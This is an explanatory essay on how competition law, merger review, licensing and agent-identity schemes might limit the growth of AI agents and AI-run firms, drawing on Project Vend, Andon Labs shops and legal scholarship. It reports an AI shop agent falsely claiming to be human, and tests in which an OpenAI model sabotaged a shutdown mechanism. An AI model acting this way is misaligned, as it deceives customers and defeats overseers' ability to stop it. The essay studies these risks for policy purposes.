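# Antitrust, licensing and capital limits as checks on the growth of AI agents and AI-run firms

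## What it means for an AI agent or AI-run firm to outgrow the rest

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust, restrains firms that gain or abuse the power to set prices or shut out rivals. Licensing requires official permission for certain kinds of business. Capital requirements make a firm, typically a bank or an insurer, fund a minimum share of its assets with its owners' money. Legislators wrote these rules with human-run firms in mind. Since 2025, a few companies have begun to hand the day-to-day management of small businesses to AI systems. One argument about AI risk is that such systems, once they became good at business, might reinvest their gains without limit and come to hold an ever larger share of the economy's resources. Whether existing institutions, or new ones modelled on them, could stop that is both a legal and an economic question.

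An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts in the world through tools, accounts or payments. A program that finds a supplier, places the order and follows up on the delivery is an agent, but one that only drafts an email on request is not. The agent's principal is the person or company it acts for. An AI-run firm is a business in which AI agents make the day-to-day decisions, whoever owns it. A shop with human clerks and human shareholders counts if an agent picks the stock, sets the prices and does the hiring. Organic growth is growth from a firm's own sales and reinvested profit, without buying other firms.

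To outgrow the rest, an AI agent or AI-run firm has to grow faster than the economy for long enough that its share of all resources rises substantially. This differs from market power, which is the ability to keep prices above the competitive level, or to exclude rivals, without losing the market. A village's only pharmacy may have market power but a negligible share of the economy, while a conglomerate with a modest share of each of a thousand markets could have little market power but a substantial share of the economy.

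### The argument from selection

The worry rests on a short chain of reasoning:

1. Resources help with almost any goal. Whether an agent's task is to sell candles or to fund medical research, it will usually do better with more money, computing power and staff.
2. An agent with an open-ended goal, such as making a business as profitable as possible, has no point at which it has enough. It has a reason to reinvest what a human owner might spend on a house or a pension.
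3. Differences in growth compound, so a modest lead in reinvestment becomes a large lead in size.
4. After a while, therefore, most resources sit with the agents that accumulate hardest, whether or not anyone intended it.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes the evolutionary version of this argument. It starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. None of these conditions requires genes. AI agents differ in their goals and planning ability, developers build new versions from old ones, and users copy what works, so Hendrycks concludes that selection will act on AI agents too.

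In Hendrycks's account, commercial competition pushes companies to give AIs more power. Suppose a company's AI has produced good advertisements for a year from detailed briefs. The company finds it more efficient to ask only for the next campaign, and such a loose goal may lead it to give the AI a bank account, control over other AIs and the power to hire and fire. Companies that hold back lose ground to those that do not. Competition also weakens constraints, because an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, and will tend to do better. Hendrycks calls the resulting agents selfish because their behaviour spreads them at others' expense, without claiming that they have conscious motives.

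*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some machines copy themselves faster than one for one, and the market cannot perfectly distinguish them from the well-functioning kind, so prices fail to steer resources to where people want them. In every stable equilibrium the fast copiers take over, all economic activity consists of AI producing AI, and human consumption falls to zero. This result depends heavily on the assumption that nobody can reliably tell the machines apart, which a working scheme for identifying agents would directly undermine.

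The argument does not by itself show that wealth will concentrate, because Hendrycks's "fitness" measures how widely a design spreads, not how much any one holder owns. An AI model that runs ten thousand shops for ten thousand unrelated owners has spread widely, but each shop may be small. For wealth to concentrate, the gains must stay with one agent or owner, or the copies must act together.

Reinvestment is also, for now, the owner's choice. An owner can take the profit out every month, however open-ended the agent's goal. Human-run companies can already retain their earnings for decades, so doing the same would not by itself set an AI-run firm apart. It would have to earn more on what it reinvests. Competition between owners might still push in the direction Hendrycks fears, since an owner who leaves the profit in the business will, other things equal, end up with a bigger one. He allows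 that coordination on an unprecedented scale could thwart selection, and law is one way to coordinate.

### How fast a share can grow

The compounding step has exact arithmetic. Let a firm start with a share s of the economy's resources, and let it grow faster than everything else by d a year, as a continuous rate. The ratio of the firm's resources to everyone else's, its odds, starts at s/(1 − s) and grows exponentially. After t years:

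odds = s/(1 − s) × e^(dt)

The firm holds half the economy when its odds reach 1, which happens at t = ln((1 − s)/s)/d. A firm that starts with 0.1% reaches half after about 13.8 years if d = 0.5, which means it gains on the rest by a factor of about 1.65 each year. If d = 2, a factor of about 7.4 each year, it needs about 3.5 years.

| Starting share | Years to half, d = 0.05 | Years to half, d = 0.5 | Years to half, d = 2 |
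|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92 | 9.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.1% | 138 | 13.8 | 3.5 |
| One billionth | 414 | 41 | 10.4 |

The last row corresponds roughly to a business with $100,000 in an economy with $100 trillion of resources. Starting small delays the outcome less than one might expect, because the wait depends on the logarithm of the starting share. By contrast, halving the growth gap doubles the wait. A firm's early share is also a misleading guide to its later share. At d = 0.5, the firm that begins with 0.1% has only 1.2% after five years and 13% after ten, but passes 95% before year twenty.

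No real firm keeps up such rates for long. To go from a 0.1% share to half, a firm must grow about a thousandfold relative to everyone else. If it relies on its own profits and the economy grows by 3% a year, then d = 0.5 requires a return of about 70% a year on all its capital, including the most recently invested dollar, with nothing paid out. At d = 2 the required return exceeds 650%. A firm takes its best opportunities first, and returns that high draw imitators. Its customers have limited budgets, and shops, warehouses and power stations take time to build. As the firm grows large, it also has to sell to and buy from an economy that is growing much more slowly. Young companies, including the big AI developers, do sometimes multiply their revenue within a year, but usually from a small base and with investors' money.

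AI might loosen some of these limits. The time it takes to find and train people ordinarily slows a firm's expansion, and a firm that can copy a competent manager at little cost avoids that delay. It would still need to find customers and floor space. The formula is best used to estimate how large a gap would have to be, and how long it would have to last, before the concern became real.

### AI-run businesses so far

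On current evidence, AI-run firms lag behind the rest. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, an AI agent ran a small shop in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Anthropic's partner was Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers. Andon Labs staff filled the fridge and acted as the wholesaler.

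The shop lost money. Claudius did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15. It told customers to pay into an account it had made up, gave discounts to nearly anyone who pressed for one, and sold metal cubes for less than they cost. For about a day it also claimed to be human and promised to deliver goods in a blue blazer.

The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025), went better. Newer models and better tools largely ended loss-making weeks, and the business spread to New York and London. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A second agent acting as chief executive helped little, approving lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. The agents still had no payment interface of their own, so a human checked every purchase.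 An employee also had to point out that a 1958 US statute bans the type of contract both agents were ready to make, which fixed the price of onions for delivery in January.

Anthropic suspects that many of these mistakes came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. That is close to the opposite of the grasping agent in the selection argument. This is only limited reassurance, because a business that wanted profit would have good reason to train the niceness away, and selection in Hendrycks's sense would favor businesses that did.

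Andon Labs has since moved from fridges to a shop. It signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and the job of running the shop with two human employees. Luna runs on a Claude model. The founders say they want to find out what agents can and cannot handle, and don't want to build a retail chain.

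The shop, Andon Market, has lost money throughout. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* put the early loss at around $13,000. After about four months, Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, citing The New York Times, put it at $62,000. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), citing the local outlet SFGate, reported that the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, which would be a loss of only $40,000. The figures may disagree because they count different costs or because someone mistook a balance for a loss. The same report put revenue far below the cost of running the AI model. New human-run shops often lose money in their first months too, so the loss alone proves little, but an agent whose computing bill exceeds its revenue has nothing to reinvest.

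Luna's erratic management matters more than its accounts. According to Entrepreneur, it approved every request for time off, even when this left the shop without staff and forced it to close, and it posted an employee's salary in a public channel. In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Luna had forgotten the policy it had written.

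In Stockholm, Andon Labs gave another agent, Mona, a café's lease, budget and full operational authority. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) described brisk early trade, which does not show that the café was profitable. Andon Labs delegated more here than in the office shop. When the café needed a barista, Mona advertised the job, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the offers (Fortune, 2026). Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, relayed that Mona also ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove.

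Nearly all of this evidence comes from one start-up, whose business is testing AI systems. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reported that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff. The models have improved since, and in September 2026 the company opened a waiting list for Pion, an agent that it says can run any company autonomously, with access to email, phone and banking. If outsiders use it, the sample will soon be much larger.

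### Who answers in law

AI agents are not legal persons. They cannot own property, owe a debt or answer a lawsuit in their own name, so the law acts on the people and companies that own and operate them. The AI agent Luna told Sherwood News, "I own and operate Andon Market," but it does not own the store. Andon Labs signed the lease, obtained the permits and, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, formally employs the staff.

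That arrangement is simple when one company is responsible for one shop, but it gets harder as the principal supervises less. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) imagines a founder who sets several agents to work on a start-up and then leaves them unsupervised. One scrapes websites, perhaps against their terms of use; another mines patents for a prototype; another writes forecasts that may mislead investors. A human who did these things might commit a civil or criminal wrong. Kolt notes that it is difficult to hold the founder vicariously liable, that is, liable for wrongs committed by someone or something else on the founder's behalf. He calls the agents "de facto" subjects of law, meaning that they obey or break the law in practice, but any penalty has to fall on someone else.

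Every proposal for restraining AI-run firms has to work through those human and corporate principals, or else change the rule. Six views compete:

- Merger control (the official review of acquisitions, usually before they close) and ordinary rivalry are enough, because a firm that grows by serving its customers better should be free to grow.
- The state should identify and license agents so that each one leads back to a responsible party, perhaps through a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run.
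- Agents should post capital or carry insurance, so that no AI-run firm can take risks whose costs it could never pay.
- Legislators should cap the size of firms and bar a single firm from operating in certain pairs of businesses, since size itself brings power, however the firm came by it.
- Taxes on profits or wealth should slow the growth of AI-held resources, which leaves firms free to compete while shrinking the gap that compounds.
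- None of these measures would hold for long, because AI-run firms rich enough to need restraining would capture their regulators or outlast them.

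## The view that merger control and rivalry are enough

Those who think existing institutions are enough point out that a firm can outgrow the economy only by buying other firms or by earning more than they do and reinvesting. They argue that merger control stops a firm from jumping ahead by acquisition, since competition authorities already review large purchases. They also argue that rivals compete for high earnings, which keeps the growth gap d small or short-lived.

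### How rivalry limits a single firm

A retailer whose agents predict demand unusually well probably rents the underlying model from a developer that also sells to its rivals. Anthropic, for example, sells access to the Claude models, one of which runs Andon Market. Once a rival rents the same model, both shops waste less and can cut prices, and most of the gain goes to customers. The retailer keeps earning unusually high returns only from things others cannot rent or copy, such as private sales data, a good location or a model that its developer keeps to itself. The last of these deserves the most attention, because a developer could use its best model to run its own firms and sell everyone else a weaker one.

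Economists since Ronald Coase in 1937 have also argued that a firm stops growing when managing one more activity costs more than buying it on the market. Management costs rise with size because reports lose detail on the way up a hierarchy and managers pursue their own ends. Agents might lower these costs, since copies of one model need little training and can share records. Project Vend gives some reason for doubt, because the agent that Anthropic added as chief executive mostly shared the shopkeeper's leniency. A firm staffed by copies of one model may also make the same mistake in every branch at once.

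The historical evidence for this view is that leaders in digital markets often fall. Barnett (2026), a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* that these markets go through periods of stable leadership, which new technology suddenly ends. Nokia and BlackBerry looked unbeatable in mobile phones until the iPhone and Android arrived in 2007 and 2008. Microsoft Office, once the clear leader in office software, had 48% of users in a 2022 survey, against 46% for Google's suite. Some of his examples are weaker. He cites the collapse of Cisco's share price after March 2000, but a firm can lose most of its market value without losing its customers. He also cites the fall in the share of American teenagers using Facebook, from 71% in 2014–15 to 32% in 2022, but over the same period the share using Instagram,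 which Facebook's parent company Meta also owns, rose from 52% to 62%.

*Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, a white paper from the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), gives reasons to expect competition in AI to continue. A chatbot does not become much more valuable to each user as more people use it, unlike a messaging service, which is useless without other users. Data is becoming easier to obtain, partly because developers can generate it synthetically. Investors keep funding new entrants, and AI services specialise by task, so no single product need dominate them all. ICLE also points out that OpenAI and Anthropic grew while Google, Meta and Microsoft already held vast amounts of data, money and computing power.

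In July 2026, senior staff at several leading AI developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. A company with no serious rivals could slow down whenever it liked. The signatories wanted governments to support a joint slowdown, so they had a reason to stress the pressure, but their statement is more direct evidence about today's market than the fate of Nokia.

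Rivalry of this kind limits any one firm, but does much less to limit AI-run firms as a group. In the phone market, rivals displaced the leading makers, and a different pair of firms became dominant. If AI-run retailers became more efficient than human-run ones, they could displace one another every few years while their combined share of retail kept rising. That might be harmless if the retailers had unrelated owners who took out the profits, but it would worry anyone concerned about how much AI agents control in total.

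### How merger control works

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice (DOJ) share the job of reviewing acquisitions. A large deal goes through five steps:

1. **Filing.** Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, the parties must notify both agencies of a deal above a certain value, $133.9 million in 2026. Smaller deals above that line also have to meet a test of the parties' size, and some kinds of deal are exempt.
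2. **Waiting period.** The parties may not close the deal for 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer, while the agencies take a first look.
3. **Second request.** If one agency has doubts, it demands internal documents and data. The clock then normally stops until 30 days after the parties comply, which can take many months.
4. **Legal test.** The Clayton Act forbids an acquisition whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". The agency has to persuade a judge, so it must define a market and predict what the merger will do to it.
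5. **Remedy.** The court can block the deal. More often the parties abandon it or settle, either by selling off part of the business or by promising to behave in a certain way.

For step 4, the agencies often use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share of a market. A market of ten equal firms has an index of 1,000. When a firm with a 20% share buys one with 15%, the index rises by 2 × 20 × 15 = 600. The agencies' 2023 guidelines set a presumption against a merger that raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800.

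The index measures concentration within one market, so it works poorly as a check on a firm's share of the whole economy. If an AI-run conglomerate holds 1% of each of a thousand markets and buys another 1% of each, the firm doubles in size, but the index rises by only 2 points in each market, far below the level that would concern the agencies. An authority could still object for other reasons, such as the firm buying a supplier that its rivals depend on, but not because of the firm's size alone.

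The effect of the five steps also depends on who runs the agencies. Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026), a law firm's survey of the third quarter, describes a mixed record. In August the FTC won a permanent injunction that stopped Henkel, which makes Loctite construction adhesives, from buying its main competitor, Liquid Nails. The DOJ let the building-materials company CRH buy a rival on condition that CRH sell two asphalt plants. The DOJ also began to offer merging firms narrower and faster second requests in return for concessions. When it declined to challenge Paramount's $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, twelve states sued, then settled for promises that included releasing 30 films a year in cinemas.

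By then the DOJ's antitrust division had lost its chief, Gail Slater, whom the administration forced out in February 2026. An opinion column, Semafor's *How the Trump administration learned to stop worrying and love big business*, linked her departure partly to well-connected consultants who appealed to officials above the division to obtain settlements. Defenders of merger control can reply that states and private plaintiffs also sue, as they did over Paramount. Such suits are a real safeguard, but the private plaintiffs failed to halt that deal and the states won only promises.

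### What happened to recent AI deals

In September 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, confirmed that it would buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open AI models, for $12.93 billion. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026), a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis, reported in December that the DOJ was examining whether the deal would close off a main distribution channel for AI models and whether it would tie the developers who use that channel to Nvidia's chips. Ten civil society organisations had also asked European authorities to investigate, despite Nvidia's pledge to keep the platform open and neutral between chip makers.

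The EU normally reviews a deal only if at least two of the firms each have EU-wide sales above €250 million, and Hugging Face's annual revenue is only about $150 million. This test misses start-ups that are valuable because of what they might become, whereas the American test is based on the deal's price. The European Commission got round this gap in 2024, when it reviewed Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a small Israeli software company, after a referral from Italy. The Commission cleared the deal, but Nvidia contested its right to review it. Bologa reported that an EU court would rule on the point in December 2026.

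Some deals are structured to avoid the filing step. In a hire-and-license deal, a large company hires a start-up's key people and pays for a licence to its technology without buying the start-up. Microsoft did this with the AI developer Inflection in 2024, for about $650 million. In July 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion for a licence to the technology of Windsurf, which makes coding tools, and hired its chief executive. In the United States, companies do not ordinarily have to report a non-exclusive licence and job offers as an acquisition. Authorities can still treat such a deal as a merger. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority ruled in September 2024 that the Inflection deal was a merger within its powers, though it then cleared it.

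This gap could matter more for AI-run firms than for AI developers. Much of an AI-run business may consist of software, customer records and the instructions its agents follow. A competitor could license all of those, and there might be no staff worth hiring.

Barnett would leave many such arrangements alone. He finds that AI developers typically have non-exclusive partnerships with several large platforms, which supply money and computing power that the developers could not easily get otherwise. He argues that these partnerships lower barriers to entry. He criticises the DOJ for trying, in its case over Google's search monopoly, to make Google report any investment in an AI company, which goes well beyond what merger law requires. His argument is strongest while the partnerships stay non-exclusive and developers can leave them.

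*FTC v. Meta* tested whether the authorities can undo a merger they had allowed. Facebook, as Meta was then called, bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC reviewed both deals and blocked neither. In December 2020 it sued, claiming that the company had bought them to neutralise threats to a monopoly in personal social networking. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta. The FTC had to show that Meta held a monopoly at the time of the ruling, and he found that Meta did not, because it competed with TikTok and YouTube for users' time. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

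The ruling supports both sides of the argument about rivalry. TikTok's competition with Meta was roughly what Barnett would predict. But the market the judge had to assess had also changed in the years since the purchases, so an authority that misjudges a merger may find it hard to correct the mistake later.

### Feedback loops that favour the largest agents

In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, the law professors Stucke and Ezrachi accept that most companies do not last, citing a study that put the half-life of American listed companies at about 10.5 years. They argue that Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft have escaped this pattern because each runs an ecosystem of linked services in which more users bring more data, more data improves the services, and better services attract more users. Regulators who act late or only impose fines do not break this loop, so Stucke and Ezrachi think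 it is far easier to keep a market open than to reopen it.

ICLE replies that these data advantages have not yet given the big platforms a decisive lead in AI. Agranat and Gal (2025), in *Fueling Concentration*, also doubt that data is the main barrier, but they describe a different feedback loop that applies to agents in particular. When many people let the same agent do their shopping, the agent's operator gains their combined bargaining power. It can threaten to buy elsewhere, win better terms and so attract more users. The operator can also combine purchases across markets, for example by using some users' torch purchases and others' tomato purchases to negotiate with a supermarket that sells both.

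This is compatible with ICLE's claim about weak network effects. A person gains little from a chatbot's other users when asking it to explain a poem, but may gain a lot from an agent's other users when it negotiates the price of a fridge. ICLE's reassurance therefore applies less as products get better at acting for people.

Whether such a market ends with one winner depends on how strongly size attracts new users. Suppose one agent has 60 users, another has 40, and each newcomer picks an agent with a probability equal to its current share. The larger agent wins the next user 60% of the time, so its expected share stays at 60%. Chance can move the split, but the larger agent's lead has no tendency to grow. If the probability is instead proportional to the square of an agent's number of users, the larger agent wins the next user 60²/(60² + 40²), or about 69%, of the time, and its lead tends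 to widen. Agranat and Gal add that existing users may also switch to the larger agent, which would widen the lead faster.

They offer no data on which case is closer to reality, and there are reasons to expect the advantage of size to weaken. A shop will not sell below its costs for long, so an agent that has already driven prices near that floor gains little from more users. Sellers can also refuse to deal with agents. Amazon has sued Perplexity, an AI search company, alleging that its shopping agent entered customers' accounts and passed itself off as a person browsing. But a seller that can turn away a small agent may lose too much business by turning away a large one.

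Competition law would struggle with an AI agent that gains leverage by acting for many buyers. In one of Agranat and Gal's examples, an agent represents 25% of a retailer's buyers, well below the usual threshold for monopoly, yet the retailer may give in to it because it cannot do without a quarter of its sales. In another, the agent represents 20% of the buyers in one market, 15% in a second and 10% in a third, and no single market share shows its full leverage. Banning agents from combining buyers' demand could also hurt users, who may get better prices because of it.

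An AI agent's bargaining power does not by itself give its operator a larger share of the economy's resources. If the agent passes every discount on to its users, the operator gets no richer. To profit, the operator has to keep part of the gain, as a fee or a cut of each sale, and that gives smaller agents room to undercut it.

### When competition law forbids a joint slowdown

One drawback of relying on rivalry is that the antitrust law protecting it also restricts coordination between rivals. Hendrycks thinks such coordination could thwart selection among AIs.

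The conflict reached a court in September 2026. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow the development of their most capable models until safety work could catch up. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind voiced support the same day. On 18 September four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in federal court in California on behalf of a proposed class of subscribers. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have required, and that this makes the subscriptions worth less. Huamani reported that they do not object to a company slowing down on its own. They also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal*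 (2026).

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some outright, such as pacts between rivals to fix prices or limit output. They judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown in AI development as an agreement to restrict output. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which softens the rules for joint research, would give only partial protection.

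Good motives may not protect the AI companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding kept buildings safe, and held that a defendant cannot justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. The companies might do better to argue that they never made an agreement, since the complaint relies heavily on public statements, and several executives can favour the same policy without promising each other anything.

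Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. OpenAI's Sam Altman answered that the companies need not wait for one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The request then seems to have grown. On 7 October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Some senators had already tried to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Other lawmakers resisted.

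American officials were mostly sceptical of antitrust exemptions for AI companies. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that companies which ask for regulation and an exemption together want barriers against challengers, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He stressed that this was his personal opinion. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI developer Cohere, made a similar complaint. Stanley Woodward, then in charge of the DOJ's antitrust division, was more open. He thought existing law could accommodate work on safety but offered a meeting to any laboratory with a concrete concern.

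Much of the apparent disagreement comes from treating sharing safety information and setting a common pace as the same thing. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 statement in which the agencies said that companies could normally share technical information about cyber threats. Warnings about a model's weaknesses fit that precedent fairly well, but release dates, training budgets and the speed of development are much closer to the decisions rivals are supposed to compete on. Official guidance could make the boundary clearer, but it would not bind private plaintiffs like those who brought the September suit.

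Most of the antitrust experts polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) wanted that guidance and opposed an exemption. The Chamber is a business lobby and published the answers without names or numbers, so the poll is better evidence of the range of opinion than of how common each view is. One respondent said that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that shut out competitors.

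Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that the EU would bring AI laboratories together to discuss how public authorities could help them slow down (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown*). A day later, the EU's antitrust chief argued that competition between AI companies reduces risk (Perlman, 2026, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). Huijts, in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, thinks that EU law could permit carefully structured talks on common safety standards, as long as they do not hinder new entrants.

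A law requiring every developer to slow down would largely avoid the problem, because companies that obey a statute have not agreed with each other to slow down. But it would also be a new restraint on AI firms, which defenders of merger control and rivalry hoped would be unnecessary.

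## The view that agents should be identified and licensed

Andon Market is easy to trace because Andon Labs openly takes responsibility for it. A less open owner could run a hundred shops through agents, each under a different name, and no supplier or tax official would know they had the same owner. Supporters of identification want to fix this first, because officials can tax, cap or fine a firm only once they know who owns it. They would borrow the identity checks that banks already run on their customers. Some would also license AI-run firms and limit how fast each one can grow based on its record.

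### From knowing the customer to knowing the agent

Know-your-customer rules oblige banks, and in many countries also casinos, estate agents and lawyers, to establish who their customers are. They are part of the law against money laundering, the practice of disguising where criminal money came from. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets the international standard, and governments write it into national law. A bank has five main duties:

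1. **Identify.** The bank collects a name, date of birth, address and identity number, and checks them against documents or databases.
2. **Find the beneficial owner.** If the customer is a company, the bank looks for the human beings who ultimately own or control it, however many other companies stand in between. Many countries draw the line at 25% of the shares.
3. **Monitor.** The bank compares payments with what it would expect. A small café that receives $2 million from abroad should prompt questions.
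4. **Report.** The bank sends its suspicions to a government unit and may not warn the customer.
5. **Refuse.** If the bank cannot complete its checks, it must turn the customer away.

Know-your-agent rules would put similar duties on businesses that deal with AI agents. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) divides the task into five checks. If an agent ordered $20,000 worth of candles on credit, the wholesaler would check the agent's identity (who operates it, and which person or company answers for it), its capability (which model and tools it uses, and for what) and its authority (how much it may spend, and on what). The wholesaler would also check the order's provenance (a record linking it to an instruction) and the available recourse (who can stop the agent, reverse the order or pay for a mistake). Gong adds continuing monitoring, because an agent's model may change after it passes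 these checks.

An agent may be able to do more than it is authorized to do. If it has the password to a company's bank account, it can spend the whole balance, even if its owner meant it to buy only candles. A human buyer's job title gives a supplier some idea of what that buyer may sign for, and an agent would need a verifiable substitute.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated AI agents as having identities of their own. Another 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, which are passwords for software, so their logs may not show which agent did what.

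A licence would also have to specify what it covers. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), Hsu, a former acting head of the agency that supervises America's national banks, Bankhwal and colleagues suggest a certificate for each deployed agent. It would state how independently the agent works, in what setting, which actions it may and may not take, and what controls contain it. A firm could assert these things itself, test them, or pay an independent assessor to do so. A new model, a new tool or a wider set of passwords could void the certificate. The proposal is a voluntary standard of evidence for banks, but a licensing authority could adopt the same form.

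### Tying an agent to a person, and telling agents apart

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) distinguish two kinds of identity for AI agents in *How to Count AIs*. "Thin" identity links each of an agent's acts to a human or company that may have to answer for it. "Thick" identity divides AI systems into distinct agents with stable goals, so that a penalty for a bad act reaches the agent that committed it.

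They illustrate the thin problem with a story set in 2030. A householder lets an AI agent speed up the home internet. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults models from other companies and hires an outside mapping service. Three months later the FBI arrives, because something in the chain logged on to a defence contractor's network. Each system's operator blames another, and some of the copies no longer exist. Nobody can judge whether a human was negligent until someone identifies which human sent the agent that logged on.

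In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose identifiers for individual instances of an AI system, such as a single chat session. They compare this to aviation, where an identifier refers to one particular Boeing 747 and also leads to information about others of its type. An investigator could use an agent's identifier to find the operator, and a customer could use it to look up safety certificates. They think the case for identifiers is strongest where AI systems make payments or contact people.

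Giving each instance an identifier does not settle thick identity, because a thousand instances may pursue one goal or a thousand different ones. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty misbehaves and the police always punish Anna, Betty has no reason to stop unless she cares about Anna. If each twin is content as long as either of them prospers, punishing one achieves little. Deterring the twins therefore requires knowing how their goals are related.

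What counts as one agent is even less obvious when the agent is software. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which o3, an OpenAI model, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted did so more often when the researchers told them that no other copy existed, so some systems seem to behave differently depending on whether copies of them survive.

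Arbel and colleagues argue that thick identity is worthwhile even if a human owner can pay, because owners cannot watch everything their agents do, and the point of an agent is to save them the trouble. When an employee commits a crime at work, the law can punish the employee as well as the employer, and Arbel and colleagues want an equivalent for AI. Hadfield and Koh describe the underlying difficulty as an incomplete contract. A developer cannot write down everything it wants from an agent, just as a company cannot foresee every situation in an employment contract, so the agent may pursue something its developer never intended.

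### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose to solve both problems with the A-corp, a company run by AIs. It could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued like an ordinary company, and the public record would name its human owners. The law professor Lynn LoPucki had earlier proposed banning businesses run by algorithms, which he expected to be useful mainly for crime.

An ordinary company acts through people whose authority others can check, such as directors and managers. An A-corp would act through cryptographic keys, long secret numbers that let a computer sign messages in a way that others can verify but not forge. The owner would give a master key to an AI manager, which could issue tokens granting limited permissions to other AIs and revoke them at any time. One token might let an AI read the company's email, while another might let an AI spend up to $100 until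 the end of the week.

Anything signed with a valid key or token would legally be an act of the A-corp, so the company could not argue that a junior agent had exceeded its instructions. If Claudius, the agent that ran Anthropic's office shop, had managed an A-corp, the company would have had to honour every discount that customers talked Claudius into giving.

A public registry would list each A-corp, its owners and its public keys, the numbers others use to check its signatures. It could also record what each key permits. A supplier's computer would look up the key to check, within a fraction of a second, whether an agent may commit its company to a $20,000 order. Web browsers already check the identity of websites in much the same way.

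Arbel and colleagues expect many firms to want this, but they do not think voluntary adoption would be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven van, for example, never chose to deal with its operator. Some agents would present false credentials, and some of their trading partners would prefer not to know. Arbel and colleagues would therefore require any agent doing something economically significant to act for a registered A-corp and show its credentials, and require the business dealing with it to check them. A business that failed to check might share liability for harm the agent caused. A lighter version would apply only to risky fields such as finance, health care and infrastructure.

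The necessary technology is less mature than they say. Otsuka and colleagues agree that software can already prove its identity, and that existing standards work when one principal delegates to one agent. But no standard they examined covers a longer chain, in which that agent delegates to a second and the second to a third. The trouble in the 2030 story arises in such a chain.

### Would agents respond to penalties?

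Arbel and colleagues base the A-corp's solution to thick identity on what they call the resource constraint thesis. An agent needs money, and above all computing power, to do anything. The A-corp would hold those resources, and a court could take them away. To reach its goals, a manager would therefore avoid fines and give broad permissions only to AIs that shared those goals, since a rogue AI could empty the account. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of money and close. Those that remained would behave like single agents with coherent goals, and no one would have to look inside them.

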